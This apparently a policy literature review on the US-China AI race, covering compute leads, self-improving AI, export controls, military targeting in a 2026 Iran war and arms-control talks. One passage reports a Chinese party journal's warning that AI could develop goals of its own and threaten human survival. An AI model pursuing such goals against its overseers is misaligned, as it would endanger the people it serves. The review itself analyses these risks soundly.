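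Events in 2026 have strengthened the case for a lasting lead. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. Chow (2026) reports in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* that Anthropic said in June that Mythos was edging closer to "recursive self-improvement", the usual term for AI speeding up its own development. AI-written code is the weaker evidence, because if programming takes up half of a research project, doing it instantly only doubles the project's speed. People still have to choose the experiments and wait for results. AI that also designs and runs the experiments removes more of the delay, and it makes compute more valuable because the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on how many chips it can spare. American firms have about seven times as much compute as Chinese ones.

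Rivals have copied quickly so far. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, distilled its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Arbel and Tokson conclude that AI knowledge leaks too fast for a lead to last. They acknowledge that leads in chip-printing machines and stealth aircraft have lasted for decades, and attribute this to capital, industrial capacity and manufacturing know-how. That exception may be more important than they allow, because if AI research comes to depend mainly on compute, a lead in AI will depend on chip factories too. American laboratories can also keep their best models for their own research, so that rivals have no outputs to distil.

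Chinese laboratories are also trying to build AI that improves itself. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". A permanent American lead therefore still looks unlikely, but a lead of several months may soon matter much more than it did in 2025.

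### Several finish lines

Kahl and Jim Mitre of RAND denied in *The Real AI Race* (July 2025) that there is a single finish line. They count at least five races, which they list in a summary, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*:

- The race to innovate, or the sprint to AGI. American firms have a narrow lead, which they owe partly to chip controls.
- The race to put AI to use in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Slow procurement holds the United States back.
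- The race to put AI to use in the economy. China installs the most industrial robots and has "dark factories" that run without workers.
- The race to supply the world's chips, data centres and technical standards. American investment goes mostly to rich countries, while China offers subsidised, "good enough" systems to poorer ones.
- The race to the bottom, in which both sides cut corners on safety. Kahl and Mitre want both governments to stay out of this one.

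Only the sprint to AGI has anything like a finish line. A country never finishes putting AI to use in its economy. Even the Trump administration has used more than one definition of winning. Its AI adviser David Sacks said that America wins if 80 percent of the world uses American technology. That is a measure of market share, and America could meet or miss it without anyone building AGI.

A defender of the race framing can answer that innovation decides the other contests. AI as good as the best engineers would help design robots, plan factories and write military software, so whoever had it first would pull ahead in every contest. Kahl and Mitre think China's best models are too close behind for this, because China would probably have a similar system by the time American institutions had learned to use theirs. Their reply is good if the gap stays at a few months and progress continues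 at its present speed, but it is weaker if AI starts to advance as much in a few months as it now does in several years.

Six months later Kahl went further, arguing that the two countries are on different paths. He expects American firms to stay ahead in the most advanced AI services and Chinese firms to gain ground in cheap models and industrial uses. He calls the likely result an "asymmetric" bipolarity, in which each country leads in some areas and neither dominates.

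Kahl's forecast depends on policy more than his title, *The Myth of the AI Race*, suggests. He thinks the outcome became more likely when Trump allowed H200 sales. Chinese firms may also have turned to cheap, efficient models because they lacked the chips for anything bigger. In that case, the two countries' paths differ partly because the export controls worked, and the paths would converge if China got more chips. An essay in the policy journal American Affairs offers another explanation, that Beijing has made a sincere, and possibly correct, judgement about where the benefits of AI will come from. Both explanations could be true of different parts of the Chinese system, since the state can favour applications while Zhipu aims for self-training models.

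### Slow adoption

In their essay on the AI trilemma, Mallaby and the computer scientist Sebastian Elbaum reject the idea that whoever is first wins, calling it the "singularity delusion". A frontier model does little for a country until it is put to use. Before a company can use it, Mallaby says, customers may have to agree to let an AI process their data, and someone must decide who is liable if it goes wrong. Armies and government departments have to work through their own internal politics. A country also needs data centres and electricity to run the model for millions of users. When Mallaby visited China in March, he was impressed by how much of this work Chinese firms were already doing. For example, AI cameras now inspect the undersides of bullet trains on the line between Beijing and Shanghai, a job mechanics used to do by crawling underneath.

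The best historical support comes from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who has also written for *Foreign Affairs*. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that technologies change the balance of power when many industries can use them, and that the gains go to the country that spreads them most widely. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding argues that this happened because America trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, who carried machine tools and standardised parts from one industry to the next. This took decades, and a head start of a year or two in the laboratory hardly mattered.

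Ding and Mallaby agree that diffusion matters but disagree about how good China is at it. Ding found in earlier work that China does much worse at adopting technologies across its economy than at inventing them. His argument is about adoption by thousands of ordinary firms, not showpieces such as bullet trains.

There are two good replies to Elbaum and Mallaby. First, an AI laboratory can adopt its own model the day it finishes training it, so slow adoption elsewhere will not slow the self-improvement loop much, except by reducing the revenue that funds it. Second, some uses don't need diffusion. A few people with Mythos can attack a computer network. Anthropic's preview version, which the company held back in April, could find more than ten thousand vulnerabilities in supposedly secure systems, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next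 Generation of AI*. Mallaby fears that model, which is hard to reconcile with his view that being first matters little. If a Mythos-level model is dangerous in the hands of one criminal gang, having it eight months before the gang does is very useful, because defenders can use that time to repair the flaws. Elbaum and Mallaby are probably right about productivity, where the gains need millions of users, and wrong about cyberattacks.

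### What belief in a race does

Scharre made a separate argument in *Killer Apps* (2019), four years before his essay on winning. He wrote that the real danger for each country came from the perception of a race, which would lead every country to deploy unsafe AI systems in a hurry, rather than from falling behind. This could happen even if there were no finish line or prize, because countries would act on their belief that they were in a race.

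In a made-up example, skipping safety tests raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 60 percent but adds a 5 percent risk of an accident that does 100 units of harm. If its government values being first at 100 units, skipping the tests seems to bring an expected gain of about 10 and an expected loss of about 5. If it values being first at only 10, the expected gain falls to 1 and the tests are clearly worth doing. If both governments skip the tests, each country's chance of being first returns to 50 percent and both are left with the extra risk.

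American policy since 2025 fits this quite well. Trump cancelled Biden's basic safety-reporting requirements for AI companies soon after taking office, and his July 2025 action plan, which promised to cut red tape, had "Winning the Race" in its title. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that an AI system will not do what people intend. Arbel and Tokson, who quote him, add that each side's hurry looks like aggression to the other, so believing there is a race helps to create one. But the administration also disliked regulation for other reasons, and might have cut these rules even without competition from China.

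Supporters of the race framing reply that China will hurry whatever America does, so American caution would only change who has the accident or who wins. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but fear even more that the other will get it first. This is a real problem for one country acting alone, but it is also a reason to seek an agreement, and the two governments have at least begun to talk. Trump said on 20 November 2026 that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, though China's record of their meeting gives little detail. About four days before they met, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned, as jacquesthibs reports, that AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival, but it did not call for slowing down.

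### Countries outside the contest

The race framing also leaves out most of the world. In *The AI Divide*, Sam Winter-Levy and Anton Leicht (2026) write that the United States and China together hold 90 percent of global computing power. They focus on "middle powers" such as France, India and Britain, which are rich or capable enough to use AI widely but not to build frontier models. These countries will suffer from job losses and AI-assisted crime whether or not they share in the benefits. They also depend on access that Washington or Beijing can withdraw, because they cannot stockpile AI capabilities like oil or weapons.

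Winter-Levy and Leicht see three ways to keep that access. A country can ally itself closely with one of the two powers, as Britain is doing with America. It can play them against each other, as Malaysia does. Or it can try to build its own frontier models, as France says it wants to do, though France lacks the energy, compute and talent. Whichever it chooses, it needs something that the great powers can't easily replace. ASML's machines are the best example. India's stores of professional data might be another, but only if India doesn't sell them, since data stops providing leverage once the buyer has it.

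These authors think advantages compound, because more compute makes better models, which attract more users, whose payments buy more compute. On this point they are closer to believers in a race than to Kahl or Mallaby. If America's advantages compound against France, the same should be partly true against China. They would presumably answer that China has its own huge market and AI companies, so it can run the same cycle.

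The obvious objection to this picture of dependence is that anyone can download open-weight models. Winter-Levy and Leicht reply that a downloaded copy soon falls behind and that businesses and security agencies will want the best. How much this matters depends on the task. A hospital can probably use a year-old model, but a cyber-defence agency can't if its attackers have this year's. Events soon supported their warning about access. Mallaby said that in June Washington told Anthropic not to provide Mythos to non-Americans, and that the company responded by switching it off for everyone. ASML's leverage is also limited. Mallaby points out that the company reluctantly accepted Biden's controls on sales to China because so much of its business depends on America.

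### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

Many of these disagreements come from different guesses about the future of AI. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*Foreign Affairs*, January 2026), Sullivan and Tal Feldman, a law student who used to build AI systems for the government, try to make these guesses explicit by asking three questions. Will AI progress towards superintelligence, or will it stay "bounded and jagged", meaning impressive at some tasks, weak at others and limited for a long time? Are breakthroughs easy or hard to copy? Is China racing to the frontier, or concentrating on applications and planning to imitate? Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds.

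| World | AI progress | Copying | China | Main American task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Reach the frontier first and secure it |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Manage a large lead and keep allies' trust |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Prepare defences for rapid proliferation |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to build safeguards |
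| Five | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Keep innovating and spread AI widely |
| Six | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Turn a comfortable lead into broad prosperity |
| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems before Chinese ones |
| Eight | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Compete on deployment, as with 5G |

World One is closest to what Bessent described, and it is the only world for which Sullivan and Feldman consider a new Manhattan Project. Sullivan's later view that the contest has no end date fits World Five better.

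The answers affect, for example, whether Washington should allow the sale of H200 chips to China. In World One, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten export controls as far as officials can enforce them, so Washington should refuse. In World Five, refusing is still better because controls slow China down, but the government has to avoid hindering American sales to other countries. In World Three, the decision depends on why copying is easy. A ban achieves almost nothing if China has good chips of its own, but it still delays Chinese companies somewhat if they are copying through theft or distillation. Selling makes most sense in World Seven, where controls bring less benefit and could even hurt America in the contest to spread its systems.

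When Trump approved the sales, Sullivan called the decision "nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) uses his framework to reach the opposite conclusion. It assumes that scaling AI models no longer brings much improvement, and that further progress will come from useful applications. Like Nvidia, the commentary argues that strict controls mainly hand the Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers if superintelligence isn't near.

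A plateau alone doesn't support that conclusion, because a world with bounded AI can still be World Five, where Sullivan and Feldman want to keep the controls. World Seven also requires copying to be easy. Brookings offers evidence that it is, including GLM-5, a model with good coding abilities that Zhipu built entirely on Chinese chips. But Huawei still can't make enough of those chips, so one good model doesn't show that China has an adequate replacement for Nvidia's. Later events have weakened the premise of a plateau more. The commentary appeared in February 2026, and in April Anthropic held back Mythos as too dangerous.

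Even if diffusion alone decides the competition, it is not obvious that America should sell China the chips. Diffusion needs compute too, so the sale would also help Chinese firms spread the cheap models Kahl expects from them.

Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to choose the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then protect the country against the worst of the others. They also ask which policies a government could reverse. This favours refusing to sell chips, since Washington can lift a ban later but can't recall chips already sold, although a lost market may be hard to win back too. The framework has no way to weigh the stakes. If refusing the sale does 20 units of good in World One and 1 unit of harm in every other world, refusal is the better bet as long as the chance of World One is above about 5 percent. So someone who thinks superintelligence very unlikely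 could still support the ban. But the 20 is a guess, and a large enough guess can justify almost any policy that would help in World One.

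## Military AI and the balance between the two powers

Kahl and Mitre treat the adoption of AI by armed forces as a separate race, and most of the *Foreign Affairs* essays on military AI urge Washington to adopt it faster. The essays often fail to distinguish three claims: that AI does particular military jobs better, that the side which adopts it faster gains an advantage, and that AI changes how likely war is. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others. For example, a tool can help both armies equally, giving neither an advantage, and a country can gain an advantage so threatening that its rival attacks before it is too late.

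### Better tools

Michèle Flournoy's "AI Is Already at War" (Foreign Affairs, November/December 2023) describes how the American military already uses AI. Flournoy, who was the Pentagon's policy chief from 2009 to 2012 and co-founded the consultancy WestExec Advisors, discloses that she has advised two of the companies whose products she praises.

One of them, Shield AI, made the small drone in her opening example. In a training exercise, a soldier throws it through a window, and it flies itself from room to room, sending pictures to the commander outside. (The essay dates this to 2002, presumably a misprint, since Shield AI was founded in 2015.) In her other examples, AI predicts when a ship or fighter jet will need maintenance and finds tanks and missile launchers in thousands of hours of video. It could also redirect messages when an enemy jams a network, or let one pilot control a swarm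 of drones that confuses enemy radar.

Flournoy's case is strongest for searching video, because analysts can check the results against the footage. It is weakest for her suggestion that intelligence agencies train a language model on Xi Jinping's speeches and secret reports about him, then ask it when he would use force against Taiwan. She would trust such a model only if it cited its sources and didn't invent things. But a perfectly sourced answer could still be wrong, because a leader planning a surprise attack is unlikely to announce it in a speech, and Xi has never invaded Taiwan, so there is no past invasion to test the answers against.

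Schmidt's 2023 Foreign Affairs essay relies more on examples of drones and cheap missiles. Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli drones to beat Armenia in 2020, and in 2022 Ukraine sank the *Moskva*, a $750 million Russian warship, with two missiles that cost $500,000 each. These examples are a strong argument for buying cheap weapons, but the missiles were not AI weapons, and human operators flew Azerbaijan's best-known drones by remote control. An army can have cheap weapons without AI, or AI without cheap weapons, although the two work well together because nobody can steer a thousand drones by hand.

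### Speed and adoption

Schmidt argues that AI will decide who wins because of its speed. He borrows from John Boyd, an American air force colonel, who divided each combat decision into four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. AI can do every step faster, so Schmidt expects commanders who rely on human decisions, and especially on long chains of command, to lose to teams of humans and machines.

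Suppose analysts take 60 minutes to find a target, an officer takes 10 to approve it and a missile takes 20 to arrive. AI that finds the target in one minute cuts the total from 90 minutes to 31, and the officer's approval now takes up a third of it. A commander who wants to go faster still will press the officer to hurry, or do without one. Schmidt's argument against slow hierarchies is therefore also an argument against the human half of his team, and he doesn't say how far it should be taken. It applies best to cyberattacks and incoming drones, where seconds matter, and much less to attacks on fixed targets such as factories.

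Flournoy makes the bolder claim that the first military to master AI will "reap exponential advances". The benefits she lists include faster decisions, better information, tougher networks and drone swarms. A rival could gain all of these a year or two later, and none of them explains why the first military's lead would grow. It might grow if using AI in combat gave an army data to improve its systems, but then experience using AI would matter more than having the best laboratory.

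In 2023 Flournoy thought the Pentagon was badly prepared to be first in military AI. Its buyers bought software the way they bought submarines, spending years on fixed requirements, and had little incentive to take risks. Congress tied money to particular programmes, so a tool that appeared in 2023 might have to wait for the 2025 budget. Too few staff knew how to test an AI model. Flournoy wanted a corps of military technologists, a part-time reserve of tech workers, specialist buyers and more flexible funding. Schmidt, who chaired the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board for four years, made similar complaints and noted that major weapons take more than ten years to design and deploy.

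Flournoy also asked for safeguards beyond the Pentagon's 2020 principles, which already required it to test AI systems, define their uses and be able to switch them off. She wanted vendors to disclose where their training data came from, and users and developers to fully understand how the models behaved. She thought these safeguards would help adoption, because after the first disaster soldiers would stop trusting the tools and politicians might ban them. That is sensible, but her standard of understanding would exclude every large language model, since even the developers don't fully know how one reaches its answers.

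Sullivan agrees that safety speeds adoption but concedes that ethical limits will make military competition harder, because rivals are unlikely to accept them. The Pentagon has since put more weight on speed. In January 2026 Hegseth announced a strategy for an "AI-first" force. Ferguson reports that Shyam Sankar of Palantir, a software company that sells to the Pentagon, wants new models in military use within 30 days of their public release. That would leave little time for the testing Flournoy had in mind.

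Flournoy and Sullivan apply their arguments to Taiwan. China would fight close to home, while America would have to send smaller forces across an ocean, and Flournoy thinks large numbers of cheap unmanned craft could partly offset this disadvantage. Sullivan calls deterring a war over Taiwan Washington's top military priority. He wants to use drones, uncrewed boats and scattered sensors, along with long-range missiles and closer sharing of technology with allies, to make the likely losses from an attack too high for China.

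This is plausible for defence, because an invasion fleet would have to cross open water where sensors could find it. But small drones have short ranges, so America would need to put them on or near Taiwan before the fighting started. China is also strong in mass production, and if the contest depends on making cheap drones by the hundred thousand, the factories Wang writes about matter at least as much as the laboratories Schmidt writes about.

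### The war in Iran

The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was a large test of AI in targeting. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines the Pentagon's data on one display and supports each step from finding a target to hitting it. The *Financial Times*, which Ferguson quotes, reported that Maven was used alongside Anthropic's Claude and that American forces struck more than 2,000 targets in four days. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) gives a figure of more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

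These figures show that the military could attack very quickly with AI's help, but not how much of the speed came from AI. The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are ready and how many targets planners chose before the war. Ferguson thinks press reports almost certainly exaggerate AI's importance. He adds that rapid targeting used up munitions that will take many months to replace, and that it didn't stop Iran from closing the Strait of Hormuz with threats, mines and a few drone strikes. Iran was also a much weaker opponent than China would be, so the war provides little evidence about a contest between two militaries that both have AI.

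One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India (September 2026) reports in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role Claude had in the strike, if any. The Next Web (June 2026) reported this in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*

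Nobody has publicly established whether Maven proposed the school as a target, whether Claude processed information about it, or what the person who approved the strike had seen. The explanations could all be partly true. Old intelligence would mislead a human analyst too, but an analyst with more time is more likely to notice that it is old. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If twenty people divided them up and worked around the clock, each person would have about 29 minutes per target, and with two people it would be less than three minutes. Amodei's assurance about the final decision therefore means little unless we know how many people reviewed the targets and how much of that work they did before the war.

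Flournoy had warned that AI could misidentify targets and that an enemy might cause such errors by corrupting American data. If the press reports about Minab are right, a target was misidentified there without any enemy interference.

### Chips and the Chinese army

China's army wants many of the same tools. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Sam Bresnick, 2026) draws on a study of thousands of the army's procurement documents by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Bresnick works. The army is asking for drone swarms, robot dogs, satellite-targeting algorithms and undersea sensors that might track American submarines. It also wants software to help commanders make decisions, partly because Chinese strategists distrust their inexperienced officers. Many contracts are small and have short deadlines, which suggests the army is trying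 out many ideas cheaply. The documents are evidence of what the army wants, which may be well beyond what it can use in battle.

Bresnick argues that a shortage of advanced chips would hurt some of these projects much more than others. Running large language models and combining data from many sensors take a lot of compute, but recognising a ship or a tank in a picture often doesn't. Export controls are therefore more likely to hold back China's planning software than its drones, and Sullivan and Flournoy expect drones to matter most around Taiwan.

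Dohmen and her co-authors argued that the Chinese army could smuggle the few advanced chips it needed. Bresnick agrees that smuggling is widespread, but says American chips also help the army indirectly, because Chinese companies use them to train models that the army then adopts. DeepSeek appears repeatedly in the procurement documents, and tighter controls could slow its next model. Bresnick calls the controls a "delaying tactic" that gives the Pentagon time, so their military value depends on whether the Pentagon has overcome the obstacles Flournoy described.

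### Whether AI makes war more likely

Schmidt, Flournoy and Sullivan all expect American strength in AI to deter China. In his June working paper, Ferguson argues that it could provoke China instead. An attacker with a model like Mythos needs to find only one flaw, while a defender has to find and fix them all. Xi might therefore fear an American cyberattack and act first, most obviously by taking control of the Taiwan Strait and TSMC. He might not need to invade, because China could claim the right to collect customs duties on goods entering Taiwan and leave Washington to decide whether to fight over it.

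Ferguson compares the present to 1945–49, when only America had the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in those years but did not attack America, so the comparison fits his customs scenario better than it fits a large war. His account of China's motive is less convincing. He cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months, and waiting that long would be much safer for Xi than risking a war. Ferguson could reply that the next American model would create the same fear.

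Ferguson and Schmidt disagree about how Taiwan's chip industry affects the risk of a Chinese invasion. In 2023 Schmidt wrote that the industry deterred an invasion because China would not want to destroy its largest source of chips. Ferguson sees the industry as a reason for China to seize the island. Export controls may explain part of the difference, since China has less to lose if the factories are destroyed when it can't buy their best chips.

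Whether military AI deters China or provokes it probably depends on the kind of AI. Drones that can sink ships near Taiwan are little threat to China unless it sends ships there. A cyber weapon that could disable China's military command is a threat whatever China does, and gives China a reason to strike early in a crisis. Mallaby's suggestion that parity might be safer is more persuasive for weapons of this second kind than for military AI in general.

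### Arms control

In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and the political scientist Graham Allison argued for an agreement between America and China to limit AI. They argued that bitter rivals can still find shared interests, as Washington and Moscow did when they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, limited missile defences and worked together to stop other countries from getting the bomb. America and China were the only countries able to train the most advanced AI, which gave them a brief chance to set limits. Kissinger and Allison wanted the two countries' leaders to begin with a private conversation, helped by a group of scientists from both countries, and eventually to create an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites.

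They reject a pause in AI development or immediate control by a world body, because no great power has ever given up a technology it feared a rival would use against it. The same reasoning limits what the talks they propose could achieve, but it leaves room for agreements that both sides would find useful even while competing, such as one to keep dangerous models away from terrorists.

Ferguson is more ambitious and wants a détente built on AI arms control. He writes that the Soviet Union wouldn't discuss limits on its arsenal until it had caught up, but that China should want limits now because it is behind and vulnerable. But the Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable in 1946. As Kissinger and Allison recount, it rejected an American plan for international control of atomic weapons and built its own bomb within three years. China might likewise see a limit as a way to keep it in second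 place. Ferguson and Mallaby both call for the two countries to stop Mythos-level models from spreading, which is easier to defend because both countries would benefit.

Kissinger and Allison concede that AI is much harder to inspect than nuclear weapons, which are physical objects that inspectors can count. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, also examine what makes military AI hard to control, but they think steps taken now could make later agreements more likely. A drone that needs a human's permission to fire can look exactly like one that doesn't, and its owner can change the software after the inspectors leave. Large data centres are easier to find, and inspectors could count the chips in them. Limits on training the biggest models might therefore be easier to check than limits on how an army uses a small one.

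### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent, who gave more detail on military AI the next day.

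Bessent described two different promises. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, which would cover the choice of each target. He then said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." A government could keep the second promise by having its leader order a war and letting software choose every target. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. In 2024 Biden and Xi made a narrower but clearer agreement that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

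China's state news agency emphasized other topics from the meeting. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) leads with a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability" and an agreement to draw up an action plan for it, followed by trade and the fight against drugs. Its leading points do not include human control of military AI, which Bessent called one of the trip's major achievements. The two governments also left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

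Both leaders give up little by promising that a human will launch any major operation, since neither is likely to want software to start a war without him. Their earlier agreement in September to set up a channel for AI safety, reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), may prove more useful. If an automated weapon fires by mistake near Taiwan, each government will need someone on the other side who can quickly explain what happened.
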